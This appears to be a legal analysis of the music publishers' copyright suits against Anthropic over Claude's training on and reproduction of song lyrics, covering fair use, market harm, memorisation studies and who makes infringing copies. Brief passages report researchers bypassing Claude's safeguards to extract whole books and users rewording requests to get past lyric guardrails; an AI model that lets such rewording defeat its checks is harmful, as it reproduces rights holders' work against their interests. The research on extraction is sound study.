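A single chatbot answer can do more harm to a songwriter than to a novelist because it can hold an entire lyric but only a tiny part of a novel. Fifty words, roughly the most that anyone got from Meta's model in *Kadrey*, would be a negligible part of a 100,000-word book but a sixth of a 300-word lyric, and possibly its whole chorus. A limit on quotation that protects novelists could therefore fail to protect songwriters. Short extracts can matter even with books. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a magazine's use of about 300 words from a former president's unpublished memoir was not fair use.

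A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, and a popular lyric appears on lyric sites, fan pages and forums, more often than most books do. Developers remove duplicate pages, but two sites can surround the same lyric with different text, so some copies may well survive. But Judge Alsup found training to be fair use even while assuming that the models had memorised the authors' books, so songwriters would still have to show that the memorised words reached users.

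The density of expression in lyrics is probably the difference from Bartz that carries the least legal weight, though it may seem the most obvious. Novels and poems are also highly expressive, and Judge Alsup saw nothing wrong in a model learning style from them. The fact that Claude learns to write lyrics from lyrics would not distinguish the case either, since the models in Bartz could learn to write novels from novels. He thought copyright allowed that as long as the new text did not copy the old.

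Books contain explanations, arguments and facts that a general assistant can use in almost any task. Much of what a lyric adds to a very large corpus, such as rhyme, metre and the shape of a chorus, is useful mainly for writing verse, which brings the purpose of the copying closer to the songwriter's own. Anthropic can answer that lyrics also contain idiom, slang and references that people use in ordinary conversation, and that a model trained without lyrics would understand people less well. Neither side can establish this by reasoning alone, but Anthropic could train two otherwise identical models, one with lyrics and one without, and compare them on tasks unrelated to songs. If they performed equally well, Universal, Concord and ABKCO would have much better evidence for their claim that the lyrics served only to produce lyrics.

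### The motions in Concord I

In their motion of 23 March 2026, the three companies relied heavily on Amodei's statement that AI models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because doing so is illegal. The statement is a useful admission about answers that repeat lyrics word for word, but it isn't an admission that training on lyrics is unlawful.

Outside groups filed briefs on both sides. Eight music organisations, including the Recording Industry Association of America and the National Music Publishers' Association, supported the motion in *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2026). The Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild also backed it, arguing that Anthropic's training was not transformative and interfered with licensing deals (Publishers Weekly, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic.

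In its own motion of 20 April, Anthropic played down the importance of lyrics, saying they had come in with the rest of the web. This protects it from the charge that it collected lyrics in order to reproduce them, but on 17 August the publishers replied that under *Warhol*, a company with no particular need for their lyrics has no justification for copying them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). They added that using Claude for coding or drug research has nothing to do with song lyrics.

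Anthropic is in an awkward position whether or not it says it needed lyrics. If it says it did, it has to explain why, and the obvious answer is that a model needs lyrics to be good at lyrics. If it says it didn't, it has to explain why it neither filtered them out nor paid for them. Lyrics are fairly recognisable, so expecting a filter would not have been unreasonable.

But Anthropic's lack of need can't hurt it much unless the companies first persuade Judge Lee that training and the songs have similar purposes. In *Warhol*, the need for a separate justification was greatest where the two uses shared a purpose, because the copier was then competing with the original. If Judge Lee decides that training has a very different purpose from the songs, that difference will largely justify the copying.

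The argument may also apply too broadly. Claude would hardly change if Anthropic removed any 499 songs, or almost any 499 books, from its training data. If owners could defeat fair use by showing that the model did not need their particular work, nearly all of them would succeed, even though a developer plainly could not remove all of their works. Judge Lee could avoid this problem by asking whether Anthropic needed lyrics as a category. Anthropic's statement that it had no particular need for lyrics would be more damaging on that question.

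### Judge Lee's remarks in October

Judge Lee heard the motions in an all-day hearing on 21 October. She appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use, and asked how to "slice and dice" the case.

The remark about mash-ups is hard to reconcile with *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), which binds her. The defendants' book combined Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with characters and scenes from *Star Trek*. It copied Dr. Seuss closely without commenting on his work, and the Ninth Circuit held that it was not a fair use. Calling Claude's mixtures mash-ups does not by itself make them fair use, though they may differ from that book, particularly where they take only a phrase or two from a song.

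The judge was less favourable to Anthropic at the 30 October hearing, where she complained of unclear answers about the categories of output. She called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", Law360 reported. Her comments at the two hearings are compatible, because she could find a legal theory plausible and still be unable to apply it without knowing how many of Claude's answers were exact lyrics, altered lyrics or new ones. Her interest in the categories suggests that she thinks Claude's output may affect whether training is fair use, or at least that she has to rule on the output separately.

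The judge appears not to have ruled on either motion by early December 2026, and questions at a hearing are a poor guide to how a judge will rule. On 4 November she dismissed claims in Concord II, but that was a different case at an earlier stage, and the dismissal did not decide these motions. She could grant one side's motion, deny both and send the issue to trial, or rule that training was fair use and leave a jury to decide about some kinds of answer.

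The last of these outcomes would suit Anthropic in the Sony and Warner case. If training is fair regardless of what the model later writes, the publishers would have to find infringing answers song by song, and their complaint gives examples from only six songs. If the model's answers help decide whether the training was fair, the result could vary between models, and Anthropic's defence should be stronger for recent ones if its later guardrails work as well as the company says.

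### Where the appeals courts stand

On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross built a legal search engine that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each judgment. Ross paid a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and several passages from judgments, rated by how well they answered it. The contractor copied thousands of headnotes to make the questions.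 The trained system replied to users with passages from judgments, which anyone may copy. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court agreed that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, to become a direct competitor.

The facts of the Ross case weaken Anthropic's third premise. Ross's search engine returned only judgments, so its users never saw the headnotes copied for training, yet the copying was still not fair use. If Judge Lee finds the Third Circuit persuasive, Anthropic will have to show both that its copies were internal and that it did not use them to build a competitor to the songs or to the services that license them.

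The ruling is easier to distinguish from this case on the other points. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) notes that Ross's system was not generative, was trained on legal summaries with relatively little creativity, and competed more directly with the company whose work it had copied. Lyrics are far more creative than those summaries, which helps the music publishers. But Claude is a general assistant, and only a small part of what it does resembles the work of a lyric website or a songwriter.

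The Third Circuit stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expected litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

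In April 2026, however, the Third Circuit held in *ASTM v. UpCodes* that a website was probably making fair use of technical standards when it republished them word for word to tell people what the law required, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Together, the two decisions make the outcome depend on how close the copier's purpose is to the owner's, which is also the central disagreement over lyrics.

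None of this binds Judge Lee, whose court is in the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit's September 2026 decision in *Doe v. GitHub* concerned copyright management information, not fair use. It has not had a chance to decide fair use in the two training cases from her district, because Anthropic settled *Bartz*, and *Kadrey* is still before Judge Chhabria. An appeal in *Concord I* could give it that chance. A losing party can normally appeal only after a final judgment, but a trial judge may certify an important legal question for early appeal, as the judge in the *Ross* case did.

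## Harm to the market for songs and lyrics

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of the copying on the potential market for a work or on its value. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about it more than about any other part of fair use, and it gives music publishers a chance to supply evidence that the book authors lacked. Sony and Warner allege three kinds of harm:

- Claude supplies the words of existing songs, so people have less need of the licensed sources.
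- Anthropic trained Claude on the songs without paying a licence fee.
- Claude writes new lyrics that copy no particular song but compete with the old ones, which lawyers call market dilution.

Market harm counts in copyright law only when the use takes the place of the work, or of something its owner is entitled to license. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court observed that a parody, like a scathing theatre review, may kill demand for the original without replacing it, and that copyright law gives no remedy for that loss.

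In *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix*, the Ninth Circuit considered the harm that would result if copying like the defendant's became widespread, not just the harm the defendant had done. That helps Sony and Warner, who did not quantify their losses in the complaint.

### Lyrics that Claude supplies

Universal, Concord and ABKCO argue in *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that a user who gets a song's lyrics from Claude does not need to visit a lyric website, which then earns no advertising revenue to share with the publisher. They add that when Claude works their lyrics into new text, it competes with other uses they license, such as samples, remixes, karaoke products and greeting cards.

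This is the least legally controversial kind of harm. Judge Chhabria wrote that he could more easily have found harm if Meta's model had been able to reproduce the authors' books, and Judge Alsup had left open the possibility of such a case. The dispute is mostly about how often Claude gives users the lyrics and how much money that costs the publishers.

When Judge Lee refused Universal, Concord and ABKCO an injunction in March 2025, they had given her little evidence on the second point. According to Loeb & Loeb, they showed no lost deals or worse terms in their existing licensing markets. But the publishers had to prove irreparable harm to get the injunction, whereas Anthropic has to prove fair use.

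### Licence fees for training

The usual objection to counting lost training fees as market harm is that the argument is circular. Anthropic needed permission, and so owed a fee, only if training was not fair use. If an unpaid fee were enough, every copyright owner could win the fourth fair use factor by showing that the defendant had not paid.

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York avoided circular reasoning about lost licence fees by counting them only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Texaco had photocopied journal articles for its researchers, and publishers already sold licences for photocopying. The RIAA and seven other music organisations argue in Concord I that a market for training licences now exists too, so counting lost fees is not circular. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in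 its May 2025 report on generative AI training. It said that unlicensed use should count against a developer where suitable licences are available, but that there may be no market to harm where licensing proves impossible.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music do not name the AI companies to which they have licensed compositions. The announced deals involving them or their parent groups include the following:

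| Date | AI company | Signed by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Udio, a music generator | Warner Music Group | Licence, with settlement of Warner's lawsuit |
| 19 November 2025 | Stability AI | Warner Music Group | AI tools for making music |
| 20 November 2025 | Klay Vision, a music start-up | Sony's and Warner's record and publishing companies | Training music-generating models on licensed music |
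| 25 November 2025 | Suno, a music generator | Warner Music Group | Licence, with settlement of Warner's lawsuit |

The Klay agreements are the most useful to the publishers. North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (2025) reports that the publishing arms of all three major music companies signed them. The other three deals were with Warner Chappell's parent, which also owns record labels, so the publishers would have to show how far those deals cover compositions. TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership* quotes Suno as saying its deal would help songwriters as well as artists get paid.

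The market widened in June 2026, when the National Music Publishers' Association announced industry-wide agreements with Udio and Klay, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers strike AI licensing deals with Udio and KLAY*. Sony Music was still suing Udio at the time.

These deals show that AI companies will pay for songs. They are weaker evidence of a market for lyrics as training material for a general language model like Claude, because Klay, Udio and Suno make music rather than text. Two of the deals also settled lawsuits, so the price may partly reflect a wish to avoid a trial.

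This market grew while Anthropic was training without a licence, which is also awkward for the publishers' argument that Anthropic makes unlicensed training seem normal to other potential customers. Judge Lee was not persuaded by a similar argument in March 2025. She said Universal, Concord and ABKCO had given no specifics on how Anthropic's training "has affected their respective abilities to negotiate training licenses" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*). The deals in the table all came later, but the publishers would still need to show that somebody refused a licence, or paid less for one, because of what Anthropic did.

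Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument that lost fees for training licences count as market harm. Judge Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market for such licences. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria called the argument a clear loser, because the loss of a fee for a transformative use does not count as market harm even if some companies would pay it. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) interprets *Kadrey* as requiring authors to prove that the market exists and has been harmed, but on Judge Chhabria's reasoning that proof would not be enough if the training was transformative.

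The trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* disagreed and counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data, and the Third Circuit affirmed his judgment in September 2026. But he had also found that Ross's use was not transformative, so the licences will probably matter to Judge Lee only if she decides that training on lyrics has much the same purpose as the songs.

### Whether competition from new lyrics counts

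Judge Chhabria thought dilution was a much better argument. He reasoned that a work can lose its market to similar works as well as to copies. In his view, a company that trains a model on copyrighted works enables people to produce endless competing works in a fraction of the usual time, so its copying helps to undermine the market for the originals even if none of the new works infringes.

He expected dilution to hurt some authors more than others. Well-known authors with loyal readers might lose little, but dilution might keep unknown ones from ever being noticed. Still, he predicted that it would "often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor". He ruled for Meta only because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, and Fenwick quotes his remark that they and their lawyers had "made the wrong arguments". His view of dilution therefore did not decide *Kadrey*,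 and Judge Lee can treat it as advice.

Judge Alsup had rejected the idea two days earlier. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright law exists to encourage original works and does not protect authors from competition.

The Copyright Office had already taken the broader view in its May 2025 report, while acknowledging that the issue was new. It noted that the statute refers to the "effect" of a use on the market without limiting the kind of effect. It warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute the market for the kinds of work the systems were trained on, making it harder for authors to sell their works and for audiences to find them. The Office released the report as a pre-publication version, and it does not bind courts.

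Anthropic argues that fair use is "anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition", according to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026). Anthropic says that no lyric Claude writes replaces any particular lyric in its training data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supports Anthropic on this point. The argument has some force for famous songs, because somebody who wants to hear "Livin' On a Prayer" is unlikely to accept a new song about a struggling couple. It has less force for background music or advertising, where a buyer may not care which song they get.

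The publishers also have a problem with causation. The fourth factor concerns harm from the copying, so the proper comparison is between Claude as it is and a Claude trained without their lyrics. A model trained only on poetry, songs out of copyright and licensed lyrics could probably still write a passable verse. Sony and Warner allege that Claude relies on their lyrics "at least in part" when it writes new ones, but do not say how much worse the new lyrics would be if Claude had not been trained on theirs.

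### How streaming services divide royalties

Streaming gives the publishers an argument that the book authors did not have. According to Complete Music Update (2026), eight music trade groups explained to Judge Lee that a subscription service sets aside money for rights holders and divides it by their shares of total plays. A new song can therefore reduce an older song's income even if people play the older song just as often.

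Suppose a service has $1 million to pay for compositions in a month when its users play songs 200 million times, and one publisher's songs account for 20 million of those plays. AI-generated songs then attract 10 million plays. The publisher's payment depends on whether these new plays replace other listening or add to it.

| Situation | Total plays | Publisher's plays | Publisher's share | Payment |
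|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI songs | 200 million | 20 million | 10% | $100,000 |
| AI songs replace other listening evenly | 200 million | 19 million | 9.5% | $95,000 |
| AI songs add to listening | 210 million | 20 million | 9.52% | $95,238 |

In the last case, the publisher loses $4,762 even though people play its songs as often as before, because the pool has stayed the same size. It would lose nothing if the AI songs attracted enough new subscribers to enlarge the pool by 5%.

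Anthropic can fairly reply that a successful new song by a human writer has the same effect on the market, and nobody calls that a copyright harm. The publishers have to rely on the scale and speed of AI writing to distinguish AI-written songs from human ones.

The publishers may also be able to limit the loss by contract. Music Week's *Sony Music Group and Spotify reveal expanded global licensing deals* reports that all three major publishers now license Spotify directly in the United States, moving away from the model based on the federal Copyright Royalty Board. In October 2026 Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, called on streaming services to pay less for AI music, according to Digimuziek's *Universal-baas heeft de blues ‘AI-slop vervuilt de hitlijsten’* (2026). If the services agree, human songwriters will keep more of the royalty pool.

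### The studies in the complaint

The publishers cite two studies to show that AI writing can replace human work. Neither study is about songs.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers trained on graduate creative writing programmes. The writers and the models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. In the version the researchers posted in October 2025, 159 expert and lay readers chose between pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

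When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for choosing the AI passage was 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference. Lay readers' results were mixed. After the researchers finetuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. The publishers cite an August 2026 revision when they state that lay readers favour AI text for its quality.

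The finetuning result is good evidence that a model trained closely on one writer can produce a convincing substitute, and the passages were about as long as a lyric. But Anthropic is not accused of training a separate Claude on each songwriter's catalogue. Ordinary prompting is closer to how people use Claude, and in that test the experts preferred the human writers. Lyrics also have to work with a tune, and people reading prose can't judge that.

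The second study, by Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025), measured demand for freelancers on an online platform after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers sorted job advertisements into 116 groups of skills and classified each group by whether AI could replace the work, assist it or leave it unaffected. For replaceable skills such as writing and translation, demand fell 20–50% relative to the trend expected without ChatGPT. The drop was largest for jobs lasting one to three weeks.

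This supports the claim that buyers replace some commissioned writing with AI, but evidence about freelance writers and translators is a poor guide to the effect on professional songwriters. A lost commission is also different from a fall in the value of an existing song. The publishers own existing songs, and the fourth fair use factor protects the value of those songs.

### AI music on streaming services in 2026

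Streaming services receive much more AI music than people choose to hear. The streaming service Deezer reported in January 2026 that it was receiving about 60,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day, or 39% of new deliveries. It also found that up to 85% of the plays of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had faked them to collect royalties.

Universal's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, told investors in March 2026 that AI music made up less than 0.5% of organic consumption, or genuine listening, according to AI Musicpreneur. The ten leading AI acts of 2025 ranked between 7,049th and 92,141st worldwide. Anthropic's April motion quoted Nash's statement that Universal saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. The National Law Review contrasts this with Universal's warning, in its 2024 lawsuit against Suno, that AI works would "overrun"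 its catalogue.

Sony and Warner did not make that statement, but they draw on the same royalty pools. If AI songs took 0.5% of plays evenly from all other songs, the publisher in the example above would lose $500 of its $100,000. If Claude had written the lyrics for a tenth of those AI songs, Claude's share of the loss would be $50.

Under the fourth fair use factor, the court must also consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread, so a small loss today does not settle the question. According to PayAuthors, Universal, Concord and ABKCO pointed to AI songs crowding streaming platforms and charts in their August 2026 reply. Grainge's complaint in October that AI music was polluting the blues charts supports their argument, though it is hard to reconcile with what Universal had told investors in March.

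Very little of this evidence concerns Claude. The figures do not show who or what wrote the lyrics, and people who make songs with Suno can have it write the lyrics, write their own or get them from any chatbot. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege that people use Claude to write lyrics for songs that compete with theirs, but say that only Anthropic has the information to show how often they do.

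The publishers also cite Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how different occupations use AI. Its entry for lyricists includes requests to "write narrative, dramatic, lyric, or other types of poetry". "Lyric" here describes a type of poem, so the entry is not evidence that people are writing songs with Claude. Anthropic's records of user requests would be more informative, but the publishers would still have to find out which of the resulting lyrics were used in released songs.

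## Song lyrics in Claude's answers

Count III of the Sony and Warner suit also covers what Claude writes for its users. The publishers allege that Claude "routinely" writes out their lyrics word for word, and that each such answer violates their rights to reproduce and display the song. Anthropic's main response to this kind of claim in Concord I is that the user who asks for a lyric, not the company, makes the copy.

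### Why models memorise popular lyrics

A trained model can memorise a passage that recurs in its training data, even though it contains no file of song lyrics. After enough repetitions, the most likely continuation of a song's first line may be the exact second line. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "extraction" to mean getting a model to reproduce memorised text exactly or nearly exactly.

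According to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), models memorise more when they are larger, when a text appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt contains more of the original. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models are also more likely to reproduce popular works word for word.

Hit songs are therefore good candidates for memorisation. *Beyond English* (2025), a study of lyrics in four languages, notes that rhyme and repetition can also influence memorisation. A chorus repeats within a song, so a single page may expose a model to it several times. Claude may well be unable to recite many of the more obscure songs in Exhibit B, even if Anthropic trained it on all of them.

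Tests on older models showed that they could recite lyrics, but not how often they did. *Measuring Copyright Risks of Large Language Model via Partial Information Probing* (2024) found that every model it tested scored perfectly at least once for overlap with the original lyrics. Models also make mistakes and sometimes invent text when asked for a literary work. A few wrong words would not prevent an otherwise faithful copy of a lyric from infringing.

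Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music quote Anthropic employees' internal discussions of memorisation. One employee wrote that large language models "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". Another document described Claude as reconstructing copyrighted training data "with little prompting effort", which helps the publishers more because it concerns how easily Claude reproduces the text. They also quote a July 2020 paper that Amodei and Mann helped to write at OpenAI. That passage is less useful to them because it concerns the risk that a model might already have seen the questions used to test it.

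### The study of books

The publishers cite Ahmed and colleagues as proof that Claude still supplies large amounts of copyrighted text despite its guardrails. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. Their best-known example was *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

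| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984* and of two books whose copyright has expired, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. It produced at least 32% of three other books. But most attempts on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. As a check, they tried a novel published too recently to be in the training data and recovered none of it from any model.

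Earlier work on models that anyone can download also found that memorisation varied. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) concludes that most models do not memorise most books, although Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the same Harry Potter novel almost completely.

The 2026 results are strong evidence that a commercial version of Claude had retained whole copyrighted works, but much weaker evidence of what ordinary users receive. The researchers had to bypass Claude's safeguards to extract the books, and the Harry Potter text cost them about $120, far more than buying the book.

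The study also did not test lyrics, and its 100-word minimum would have excluded most single verses and choruses. The publishers' claims cover sixteen public models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers found Anthropic had withdrawn from Claude's ordinary interface by late November 2025. The publishers would need similar tests with their own songs on the later models.

### Which answers could infringe

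An answer infringes a song's copyright only if it copies enough of the song's protected expression to make the two substantially similar. The publishers describe several kinds of answer, and some meet this test more easily than others.

| Kind of answer | Example | Whether it plausibly infringes |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim lyrics | The words of "Uptown Funk" | Yes, if Claude supplies a substantial part |
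| Mash-up of existing songs | A poem made from fragments of Beatles and Bob Dylan lyrics | Depends on how much it takes from each song |
| Lyrics in an artist's style | Eminem's "Not Afraid" rewritten in Beyoncé's style | Yes, if it keeps much of the original lyric; no, if it borrows only a style |
| Chords accompanied by lyrics | A song's words beside the chords that a user requested | Yes, for the words |
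| Wholly new lyrics | A song about a topic, with no existing song or artist named | No, unless lines from an existing song reappear |

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music found the mash-up and style requests in Anthropic's records. The publishers do not reproduce Claude's answers to these requests, and they do not name a song for the chords.

Copyright does not protect style alone, because Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas and methods, and a way of writing belongs with them. Otherwise the first person to write a bitter break-up song in short, conversational lines could stop others from doing the same. The boundary is less clear for music than for words. In *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict that "Blurred Lines" had infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", and a dissenting judge objected that the majority had let Gaye's family copyright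 a musical style. Claude's answers are mostly words, so a court can compare its lyrics with the original song's and look for copied lines.

The Eminem request started from an existing lyric, and a rewrite that kept the song's particular images and many of its lines would probably be a derivative work. A request for a new song that sounds like Beyoncé would not raise that problem unless Claude answered with lines from her songs. The publishers allege that Claude does answer with existing lines when users ask for lyrics in the style of particular artists.

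Mash-ups are harder to classify. Mixing two songs does not excuse copying either one, but a fragment may be too short or ordinary to protect. A trial judge dismissed a claim that Taylor Swift's "Shake It Off" had copied a short phrase about players and haters from an earlier song, finding that the phrase was not original enough to protect. The Ninth Circuit revived the claim in *Hall v. Swift* (2019) without deciding whether the phrase was protected. A court would have to examine Claude's mash-ups line by line, which may be why Judge Lee pressed the lawyers in October about categories of output.

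The chords in Claude's answers add little to the publishers' case. In *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that a common chord progression and the rhythm of its changes were not original enough for copyright to protect, even in combination. But a user who asks for chords and also receives the lyrics has a copy of the lyrics, which are protected.

When Universal, Concord and ABKCO first sued in 2023, they alleged that Claude, asked to write a song about the death of Buddy Holly, copied from Don McLean's "American Pie". The prompt didn't name the song or its writer. If Claude had written about Holly without using McLean's words, the answer would not have infringed, even if it competed with his song.

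### The fine-tuning records

The publishers also rely on a dataset that Anthropic released publicly and had allegedly used to finetune Claude. It contains conversations between early models and people hired to chat with them, and records which of two answers a reviewer preferred.

In one conversation, a worker asked the model whether it knew the lyrics of "I Am the Walrus" and asked for the first verse. In another, the model wrote that it had "an extensive database of songs and their lyrics" and then produced words from "Hallelujah". According to Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music, the reviewer chose the answer with accurate lyrics over one with inaccurate lyrics.

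The "Hallelujah" record is the more important of the two because it suggests that Anthropic's training rewarded a model for reciting a song correctly. It also concerns a song that the publishers say they own or control. The record gives some support to the argument by Universal, Concord and ABKCO that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply them. The model's remark about a database doesn't support that argument, because language models often describe themselves inaccurately and this one was predicting a plausible reply.

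The record also has an innocent explanation. Anthropic told the workers to use the model for "any text-based task", and its suggestions included asking for song recommendations or for text in a different style. None of the instructions the publishers quote tells workers to ask for copyrighted lyrics. A reviewer who preferred correct lyrics to incorrect ones may just have been rewarding accuracy. The instructions come from a paper published in April 2022, almost a year before Anthropic released Claude. Later finetuning could have taught the model to refuse requests for copyrighted lyrics.

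An internal test is better evidence that Anthropic's staff wanted Claude to work with existing lyrics. An employee asked Claude for a "coherent poem made up of fragments" of classic songs from the 1960s and 1970s. The publishers describe this as an early record and allege that employees often made such requests. The request shows that at least one employee was interested in this ability, but not why the company put lyrics in the training data.

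### Answers given to outside users

The publishers' most direct evidence is a set of answers that Claude allegedly gave to people outside Anthropic. They cite exhibits in the Concord I file that contain the lyrics of "Uptown Funk", "Redbone", "Stay", "Scars to Your Beautiful", "California Gurls" and "We Belong Together", songs the publishers partly own. They say the same exhibits contain lyrics from more than 100 songs that belong to others.

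The publishers do not quote the prompts or answers in their complaint, or say which version of Claude wrote the answers and when. An entire chorus is a much stronger example than a line quoted in a discussion of the song, and an answer from 2023 is weak evidence of how a model released in 2026 behaves. Anthropic's records should contain most of this information.

Universal, Concord and ABKCO have a larger collection of Claude's answers from their own investigation, covering all 499 songs in their first case. In their March 2026 motion, they say that a linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, compared the answers with the original lyrics and confirmed substantial word-for-word overlap. They argue that the texts are so "strikingly similar" that Claude could not have produced its answers independently.

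Anthropic objects that the companies' own agents prompted many of these answers. The companies reply that giving an unauthorised copy to an owner's investigator is still infringement, and they cite earlier California decisions that accepted such evidence. A federal appeals court took the same view in *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), where a photography company had sent an investigator to have its pictures copied. The court did not treat the request as permission, because the photography company was trying to catch infringement. Tests by investigators can therefore prove that Claude copied a lyric, but they are poor evidence of how often the public asks for one.

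The publishers try to fill that gap with Anthropic's research on how people use Claude, which lists requests to "find, analyze, or modify song lyrics" and to translate lyrics between languages. This shows that users ask Claude about lyrics, but someone who wants a lyric analysed may paste it into the prompt and receive only comments. A full translation is a bigger copyright problem because it is a derivative work even when the user supplies the original.

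### Who makes the copy

Direct infringement does not require intent, but it does require what courts call volitional conduct, which means the defendant must have directly caused the copying. Merely running a system that someone else used to copy is not enough. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that an online service was not directly liable for pictures its users had posted, because its computers had stored and passed them on automatically.

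Whether the user or Anthropic makes the copy could decide the entire claim over Claude's answers. Universal, Concord and ABKCO have dropped their secondary claims in Concord I, and Sony and Warner never brought any over Claude's users. If the user makes the copy, neither group has a claim left against Anthropic for that answer. Judge Lee may rule on this question in deciding the pending Concord I motions, before it is reached in Sony and Warner's case.

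In Anthropic's view, if Claude infringes copyright by reproducing lyrics, the infringer is the user who asked for them, not Anthropic. Anthropic's position would be like that of a shop with a photocopier, where customers choose what to copy.

Concord Music Group and the other plaintiffs reply that Anthropic chose the training data, copied it to its own servers and built the system that sends the lyrics to users. They cite *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), where the Ninth Circuit said a company can act volitionally by exercising control, selecting material for upload, download, transmission or storage, or instigating the copying. They also cite *Atari v. Redbubble* (2021), where a California court held that automated steps can be volitional if the company designed its software to perform them for its own profit. The plaintiffs also argue that Anthropic's position would make users liable for infringements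 they "never requested and could not control".

The photocopier comparison is incomplete because a copy shop's customer brings the page to be copied, while someone who asks Claude for "Uptown Funk" provides only the title. Justice Antonin Scalia drew a similar distinction in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), contrasting a copy shop with a video-on-demand service that chooses the films it offers. Claude resembles the video-on-demand service in that Anthropic supplies the content, but it resembles the copy shop in that no Anthropic employee picks the song.

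*VHT* helps both sides for this reason. The Ninth Circuit held the property website Zillow directly liable for photographs its moderators had selected and tagged for a searchable collection, but not for those that appeared automatically in listings. Anthropic chose its datasets and how to filter them, which is a form of selection. But it says the lyrics came in with a mass of other web text, and choosing a billion pages is less selective than choosing individual photographs.

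The result could also depend on the prompt. Anthropic's argument is weakest where a user asks for a song about a topic and receives someone else's lyrics, since the user did not choose the song or know that Claude would copy one. A request for a named lyric is a closer case, because the user wants the copy but Claude supplies the words. The argument is strongest where a user pastes in a lyric and asks for changes. The Eminem request begins "The following are the lyrics", so it probably belongs in the last group.

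If Anthropic wins the point, holding it liable for its users' infringement will not be easy. Judge Lee dismissed the first version of the secondary claims in March 2025 partly because the publishers in Concord I had not shown that outside users infringed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025). Some users, such as a teacher who requests a verse to discuss in class, would also have fair use defences.

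### Guardrails and the agreement in Concord I

Sony and Warner dispute Anthropic's claim that its guardrails are long-standing and effective. They say the company introduced the guardrails because of the earlier lawsuits, and that users can get around them by rewording their requests. They add that Anthropic could have removed the lyrics from its training data instead.

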